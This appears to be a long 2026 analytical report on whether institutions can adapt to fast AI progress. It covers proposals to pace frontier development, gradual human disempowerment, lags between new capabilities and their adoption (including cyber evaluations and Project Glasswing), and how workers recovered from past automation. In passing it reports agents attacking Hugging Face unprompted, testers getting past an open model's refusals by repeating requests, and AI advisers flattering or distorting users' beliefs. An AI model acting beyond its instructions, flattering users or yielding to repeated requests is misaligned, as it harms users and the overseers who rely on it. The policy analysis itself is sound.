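If a legislature takes four years to pass a law on a new technology, and technology starts changing ten times as fast, those four years would contain 40 years' worth of change at the old rate. The legislators would be voting on rules for products that had disappeared long ago. They could shorten some procedures, but people would still need time to read a proposal, object to it and challenge it in court. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day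 to say hello to another tree.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption suggests, in reply, that even if AI produced a century's worth of inventions quickly, societies would adopt them more slowly. This is less reassuring where the danger is misuse. A legislature could also use AI to work faster, but it might then delegate the judgements that people wanted the extra time to make.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a tax on automation would address only a small part of the problem. New weapons, medicines and methods of surveillance could arrive together, and each would need its own rules. Slowing the research that produces them would give institutions more time to deal with all of them.

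### What people in the industry asked for in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

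The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, added a comment that AI may progress far more quickly than societies and states can adapt. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

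The US government was already slowing some models without such a plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. Officials made these decisions with few rules and little transparency.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian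 ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He would use the time mainly for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He adds that society would have more time to decide how to use the technology. He has changed his mind about timing since 2023, when, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He now says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

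On 30 November, Amodei made his proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which suggests five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company has moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to alignment and security.

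Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time this would gain, using a model of AI progress built at the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

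These medians are highly uncertain and depend on contested assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself. They also leave out Amodei's proposal to let regulators hold a model back until its safeguards improve, which could take much longer. Still, a waiting period alone seems unlikely to provide the year or two he wants.

Delaying new models may not help displaced workers much either. If employers adopt the technology just as fast when it arrives, 5% of the workforce in the four-year example is still unsettled, just later. The delay lowers that figure if colleges and job centres use the time to help people resettle faster. The economists propose slowing adoption itself, which would lower the figure directly.

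### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a two-year delay would mean that cures come too late for some patients now alive. Supporters of delay have to argue that it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that calculation because they think nobody can estimate the chance. Amodei can reply that the cures will still be available after a delay, whereas some catastrophes are permanent.

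Rivalry makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. All might prefer a slower race, but each fears falling behind if it slows down while the others continue. States have the same problem. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

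Amodei wants to protect the American lead so that the United States has time to be careful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against the theft of models. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for this plan, because making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

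Other critics consider any slowdown inadequate. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). To stop such systems everywhere, a ban would need even more international agreement than a slowdown.

The economists' tax is less exposed to this rivalry. A country that taxes automation at home can still develop the most advanced models and sell them abroad, though its employers might lose some business to foreign firms that automate faster.

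Even if governments agreed on a pace, somebody would have to enforce it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In Karpf's view, Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown it designed could protect its lead, whatever its motives. Amodei accepts that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and several of his proposals would give powers to government agencies.

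Those powers could still prove weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours stricter measures than Amodei, supports compulsory risk reports and audits but doubts they will be effective. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he argues that a company could easily write a report that satisfies the law without revealing much. He adds that evaluators have so far received less than the employee-like access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. A waiting period would also be hard to police. An inspector would have to decide whether a model is much more capable than the last one, and then establish that nobody on the staff is using it for research.

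The extra time could also go to waste. Amodei says the question about the 2023 pause was always what people would do with the time, and the same question applies to his own proposal. Anthropic has a partial answer for itself, because it has reassigned staff and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Schools, courts and infrastructure operators would need their own plans and money. In the earlier water company example, a five-month delay would give the engineers nine months instead of four, unless the government responded to the later deadline by releasing the money for the work five months later.

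## The view that adjusting to AI can cost people their influence

A country could need its people less each year even if the water company's engineers fixed every flaw in time and the payroll clerks all found an income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people in such a country could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power.

They describe two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interest. People do this explicitly when they vote, bring lawsuits and choose what to buy. They also do it as a side effect of being needed, since institutions can't function without them. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Nobody has ever seen a large state or economy that could do without people, so it is hard to know how much of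 their good treatment depends on this need.

AI reduces the need for human workers, and people can lose influence as a result without anyone intending it. An employer or agency that replaces staff with AI gets cheaper or better work, while one that refuses may fall behind its rivals. No authority is responsible for the combined effect of these decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a gradual accumulation of such decisions, many of them rational.

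### The economy, the state and culture

Workers have influence because employers need their work and firms want to sell them things. If AI does most work more cheaply than people, wages become a smaller share of all income, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. People might still be richer than they are today. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of economic power from an absolute loss, in which people can no longer afford what they need.

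Governments depend on people for force and administration as well as revenue. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs the soldiers to obey, and automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check. If AI systems draft, apply and interpret the law, it may also become too complicated for ordinary citizens to understand or challenge.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. Cultures that made their members unproductive tended to lose out to others. AI systems can now write songs and news, and act as companions with whom people discuss them, so ideas that are bad for people could spread more easily. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people may not notice this as they would notice losing a job, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge it. For example, a public that had come to want AI to make its decisions would not feel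 that it had lost anything.

Changes in one system affect the others. An AI company can spend its profits lobbying for lighter rules, which then increase its profits. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If a state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people who used to depend on employers come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them.

### Three successful reforms

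Suppose a company automates its payroll office and lets all the clerks go. Its costs fall, payroll mistakes become rare, and the former clerks live on a generous state benefit. But they can no longer hold up everyone's wages by going on strike.

The tax authority uses AI to catch evasion, and revenue rises. When it began, 60% of revenue came from taxes on wages and 10% from AI companies. Fifteen years later, wage taxes bring in 15% and AI companies 60%. The finance minister used to worry about recessions that put voters out of work, but now worries more that three companies will move their data centres abroad.

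The legislature has AI systems summarise evidence, draft bills and check them for errors. It now passes bills in four weeks that used to take four years. AI systems also read every letter from the public and report its contents accurately. But a member who wants to halve the benefit no longer has to fear a strike or a tax revolt.

All three reforms work, and the country would score well on most measures of flexibility. Its laws keep up with technology, displaced workers get their money on time, and it moves faster than ever through Bernardi and colleagues' cycle of finding risks and responding to them. AI systems may carry out every step of that cycle, including deciding what counts as a harm. The former clerks can still vote, but they have little other bargaining power.

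Voting may be enough to preserve people's influence even if AI does their jobs and they can no longer strike. Pensioners cannot strike either, and many live on state payments, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and people still staff their governments. If machines also replaced most officials and soldiers, a government that ignored an election would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

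### Adapting to AI decision-makers

Bernardi and colleagues include a version of this danger among their three threat models. The "use" in their chain is an institution's growing reliance on AI for decisions, because AI looks cheaper or better than the people it replaces. AI systems might eventually take over from company directors, policymakers or military commanders. As their work becomes harder for people to check, institutions may turn to AI auditors, which deepens the reliance. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions at scale and nobody can oversee them. The impact could be a permanent loss of control, or some terrible decisions even if the average decision improves.

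For the tax authority, avoidance could mean keeping AI out of decisions such as whom to prosecute until it has passed trials, as a new medicine must. Defence would mean requiring an official to approve each serious decision, having auditors test the system, and legally protecting staff who report faults. A remedy would be an agency with the power to remove a harmful AI decision-maker, much as competition authorities step in against companies that harm consumers. Agencies could also pool incident reports to find faults too scattered for one office to notice.

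These measures depend on people with the time and skill to carry them out. An official with 400 cases to decide each day will probably approve most of them without much scrutiny. If the authority has dismissed everyone who could assess taxes without the software, the power to remove the software is of little use.

They also guard mainly against bad or unsupervised decisions. Even if every tax assessment in the example were correct and properly supervised, citizens would still have lost their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also suggest taxing AI revenue, making democratic processes faster and more representative, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Countries that keep people in important roles may lose ground to rivals that don't.

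### The comparison with oil states

The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends little on its taxpayers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should pass a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before losing their incentive to look after citizens.

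The paper weakens its case by claiming that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when both governments spend heavily on their citizens. Saudi Arabia does, however, have no elected national parliament. This supports the thesis better than poverty would, because the thesis allows people to be comfortable and still have no influence. But the Gulf monarchies weren't democracies before they found oil, so oil can't explain all of their politics.

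Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, discusses Norway as a test case. Oil money pays for about a quarter of Norway's government spending, and a bestselling Norwegian book blames it for social decline. The evidence for this decline includes high rates of sick leave, slow productivity growth and falling test scores. Even if oil caused all of this, that wouldn't show that Norwegians have lost control of their government.

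Norway suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that owes little to citizens' work. But Norway still taxes wages and employs human officials, so it can't show what would happen without any human labour. The comparison with oil states could understate the danger, because even the most autocratic of them needs human soldiers and an automated state might not.

### Who would still be in charge

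Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the owners of capital would keep their power. If AI systems earn no wages, the income that used to go to workers goes to the people who own the machines. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Presidents and company heads would keep their formal authority, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI does what people intend is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

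The former payroll clerks would lose their influence either way. Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no value, but he disagrees about whether the people at the top would lose control too.

The paper argues in reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if the shares are lost. The paper also argues that formal authority can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who has no say in how much they collect or what they spend it on. But the monarchy's loss of power was neither gentle nor unnoticed, since Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another.

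Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario leaves out this kind of conflict. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, in a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. The 2026 campaign by AI employees for ways to set the pace of development is a small example.

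Davidson, too, expects people to respond as the problems appear, when they will know more than they do today, and suggests leaving much of the work until then. This is the weaker part of his case, because protest is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need the protesters. A society that waits for clear proof may by then have lost some of its best means of acting on it.

Davidson's most interesting objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. Human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might pursue citizens' interests better than any politician. Each citizen could have an AI representative of this kind.

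The paper's authors reply by asking whom the AI would serve. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. Giving each citizen a personal AI representative avoids this dilemma, but whoever builds it may earn more from a flattering adviser than from an honest one. Davidson's strongest case for the thesis is a scenario in which competing companies sell AI systems that play down unwelcome truths, and the people who still want honest ones become a shrinking minority. He found this more convincing than he had expected.

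### How to tell whether people are losing influence

Figures on AI adoption are not enough to show whether people are losing influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost power, and may have gained some. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The most useful evidence would therefore come from people's attempts to change course after adopting AI.

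The thesis would gain support if:

- governments that came to rely on AI revenue paid less attention to what most voters wanted than similar governments that still relied on wages
- voters or legislators decided to withdraw an AI system and officials could not do so
- agencies failed drills in which staff had to work without AI.

This view would lose support if governments that raised little from taxes on wages stayed responsive to citizens, or if citizens regularly got automated decisions overturned. In 2025, Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, hoping it would gradually take on public procurement and reduce corruption. The title proves little, and it would be more useful to know how often officials overrule the system and whether a company that loses a contract can successfully appeal.

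Any such comparison needs a starting point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions today serve people well enough for people to correct them. If many citizens already have little influence, a later survey might lead people to blame AI for a problem it didn't cause.

The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

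In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, so this doesn't prove a general rise. Users also rated these cases more favourably than the average conversation, which supports the worry about flattering advisers. But the study covers one company's product and mostly measures potential harm. It can't show whether a legislature or an economy has become less responsive to people.

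Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring influence over collective decisions by tracking the size and membership of the smallest groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. For example, if a panel of five people decides benefit appeals by majority, any three members can settle a case, which makes ten possible groups, all of them human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human. If they take three, they can decide a case alone and people no longer can.

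If an AI system chooses which appeals reach the panel, counting seats won't reveal its influence. Moon and Boudreaux recognise this control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure, but they report no measurements of real institutions.

*AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* describes an index of how exposed countries are to such backsliding, built from 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 about the general health of democracy. The index is meant to give early warning, so a high score means that a country is vulnerable, not that its citizens have already lost influence.

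A more direct test would send human overseers some decisions they ought to reject. The tax authority could plant 100 wrong assessments among the real ones and count how many its officials stop.

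## How much time separates a new capability from its widespread use

The water company and the payroll clerks in the earlier examples have different amounts of time to adapt. A criminal can attack the water company as soon as he can get a capable model, while the clerks keep their jobs until their employer is ready to rely on the software.

Arguments about whether societies have time to adapt often treat three delays as one: the time from a capability's first demonstration until almost anyone can get it cheaply, the further time until people and firms use it routinely, and the time after that until its use shows up in profits or output. In 2026 the first delay was a matter of months, but the later two look much longer.

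### From first demonstration to cheap availability

Researchers usually measure the time between a new capability and its widespread use by how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test scores into an index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Before that, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

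What the lag means depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and counts the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. By this measure GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. The lag shows how long ago closed models reached the level open models have reached now. It predicts when open models will match today's best only if they keep up the same pace.

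*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, offers a narrower estimate, for hacking skills alone. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some requiring ten years' experience in security. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

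AISI also tested models in a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The overall estimate of the lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how models would perform against well-guarded companies.

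Other estimates of how long hacking skills take to reach open models are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October 2026. Hacking skills seem to reach open models somewhat later than general ability does, but still within a year.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run and have few restrictions. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost $85 with either of the Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that performed less well. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

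### From availability to routine use

A person can start using a chatbot in minutes, so ChatGPT spread quickly. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and in October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 800 million weekly users.

American firms have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031, though adoption often speeds up partway through.

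Census Bureau figures on firms' AI use from before late 2025 are not comparable with later ones. The bureau used to ask only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. It then began asking about any business function, which also counts a bakery that uses AI only to write its advertisements. The sudden rise between the two series is largely due to this change in wording.

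Neither figure measures how much work people do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's caution about counting users also applies to counting firms, since a firm with 5,000 staff can report using AI when only one department does. The Census figure may also miss some AI use, because managers don't always know which tools their staff are using.

### From routine use to economic effect

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies reported these figures themselves. Many of those using agents had started within the past year, so some of the benefit may not have appeared yet.

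A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang helps explain the delay. It found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Suppose a team used to make 100 code changes for every ten releases. With the largest reported gain, it would make 280 changes for 13 releases, more than twice as many changes per release. AI had sped up the writing of code far more than the rest of the job, in which somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

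This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the later stages determine the pace. Those stages may not stay slow, because developers are now trying to automate checking and testing too. Counts of releases and downloads also exclude software that a firm writes for its own use, such as a payroll tool.

### Project Glasswing as a test of the buffer

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer by keeping its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale and giving it to cybersecurity defenders first. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

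The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of use. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch partners got access, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with more from the power, water and healthcare industries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but most of them never joined. In October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access.

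The model found flaws faster than people could deal with them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Large companies can assign staff to this work, but volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

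Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
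| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 150 a week. At 23 patches a week, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But that average covers only finished patches, and by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

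The backlog probably overstates the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged 19 of 34 such reports not to be security flaws and another six to be minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced.

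*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, far fewer than the 629 on the dashboard. The ledger withholds most details until a disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That may be because most of these flaws were of little use to attackers or because the patches came in time, but the count can't show which.

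A patch protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track installation. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft released more than 1,400 security fixes in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025. This increase is worrying because administrators have to test and install all the fixes or choose which can wait.

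A published software fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one real operation in which an AI agent turned a new patch into a working attack without human help. The US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix for one flaw that attackers were already using.

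This buffer may have lasted only 16 days, from the Glasswing announcement to 23 April, when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to customers. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If so, Anthropic was restricting something attackers could already get elsewhere. AISI's tests suggest otherwise, since the institute counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

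GPT-5.5 did not end the buffer for everyone, because OpenAI could still block dangerous requests and ban customers. Downloadable models took longer to catch up. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months would have put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November, although AISI warned that the estimate might not hold after such a large jump. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that followed GLM-5.2, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in British and American government tests. Epoch's October estimate put GLM-5.3 at roughly the level closed models had reached in early spring. An attacker who needed a model without safeguards therefore seems to have waited at least several months.

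Defenders used that time unevenly. Mozilla and other organisations with their own security staff fixed many flaws. Anthropic says business customers using a less capable public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had about three times as many unpatched reports in November as in May. Glasswing suggests that access to the best model helps a defender little if nobody is available to write, test and install patches.

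### Which interval matters for which harm

The time between a new capability and its widespread use can differ from one kind of harm to another. Dangerous skills spread within months, which supports fears of AI-assisted attacks. But less than a quarter of American firms use AI, and wider use of agents has yet to raise the share of companies reporting an effect on profits, which supports the expectation that the economy will change gradually.

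Slow adoption can give workers time to adjust, but it can also leave institutions open to attack. Clerks whose employer takes five years to trust payroll software have five years to prepare, while a hospital that takes five months to install a patch gives attackers five months to use the flaw. A critic of open release argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

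Criminals also need time to learn new tools, so some harm from misuse may come well after a capability is available. According to Hackaday, of roughly 95,000 software flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had been added to the US government's list of those under attack by mid-November. Employers, by contrast, may stop hiring before their software is ready if they expect it to replace the work soon.

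Better measurements could settle much of this. For misuse, AISI could give each new open-weight model the tests that Mythos Preview passed and record when one first passes them. Software companies could publish the share of computers that still lack a fix on the day the first working attack appears. If that share falls from one year to the next, defenders are catching up.

For jobs, the Census Bureau would need to keep its question unchanged and ask how much of a firm's work AI does. In payroll, that could mean the proportion of pay runs completed without a clerk. Researchers could then compare how many years each generation of AI tools takes after its release to have a visible effect on output or profits. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades would look much weaker if that gap kept shrinking, and stronger if agents became common in large companies by 2028 while the share reporting any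 effect on profits stayed near 37%.

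## How workers and regions recover when jobs disappear

Slow adoption gives payroll clerks time to prepare, but some will still lose their jobs, and their town may recover even if they don't. Ten years later, the town could have more jobs than before, with newcomers and people who were in school when the payroll office closed holding most of them, while the former clerks still earn less than they used to. Judging a recovery therefore requires knowing who got the new jobs.

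### Wages in industrial Britain

In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for a long period in which British workers gained little from industrialisation. He estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. He thinks industry needed so much capital that most of the gains went to profits, until owners had reinvested enough to raise the demand for workers. Wages then grew quickly. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, has estimated faster wage growth during the period, largely because he measures the cost of living differently.

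Their dispute is about averages, which can't show who adjusted. Few people who were working in 1780 were still working in 1840. A handloom weaver who lost his trade in the 1820s could have died poor while average wages recovered, and his grandchildren may have been the ones who eventually earned more.

### What happened to the telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T, the main American telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Its operators, nearly all of them young women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years telephone companies installed mechanical switches for more than half of the network, so that callers could dial numbers themselves.

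Smaller cities usually switched to dial telephones all at once, but the timing varied widely between cities. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, in March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to study how mechanisation affected women's work. They compared 261 cities that switched before 1940 with about 2,600 that did not.

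The number of young telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city converted to mechanical switching. This removed about 2% of the jobs held by white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mainly hired. Because women often stayed in the job only briefly, Feigenbaum and Gross think the loss may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of women in some age groups.

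Feigenbaum and Gross then followed the women who already worked as operators. Many changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers matched census records with family trees from a genealogy website. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood. They also compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere.

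Ten years later, women whose city had converted were eight percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, and very few had found another job in the telephone industry. Women over 25 suffered most, and were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still had a job, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the conversion. Only 41% of the women in the whole sample, including the comparison group, were still working after ten years, so these effects are more substantial than they may look. The harm fell mainly on women who would have made a career of the job.

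Younger women who entered the labour market after the conversion did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because they became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear sign that their wages dropped. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Employers seem to have found new work for young women once the telephone exchanges stopped hiring them.

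The recovery was weaker where employers had less need to hire these women, such as in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing or where the Great Depression had reduced demand. This matters for AI because the young women's success depended on employers in other industries wanting to hire them.

### Places recovered from Chinese imports, but many workers did not

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to rich countries grew rapidly. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that parts of the United States specialising in competing industries had lost factory jobs without gaining enough other jobs to replace them. Many economists had expected workers in those industries to move to other industries or other towns.

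In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed individual workers until 2019. They divided the United States into commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, and measured how much Chinese competition each zone's industries faced. American demand can also increase imports, so they used the growth in China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the increase that came from China's side.

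The table compares a zone whose exposure is one standard deviation above the average with an average zone. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | Change by 2010 | Change by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

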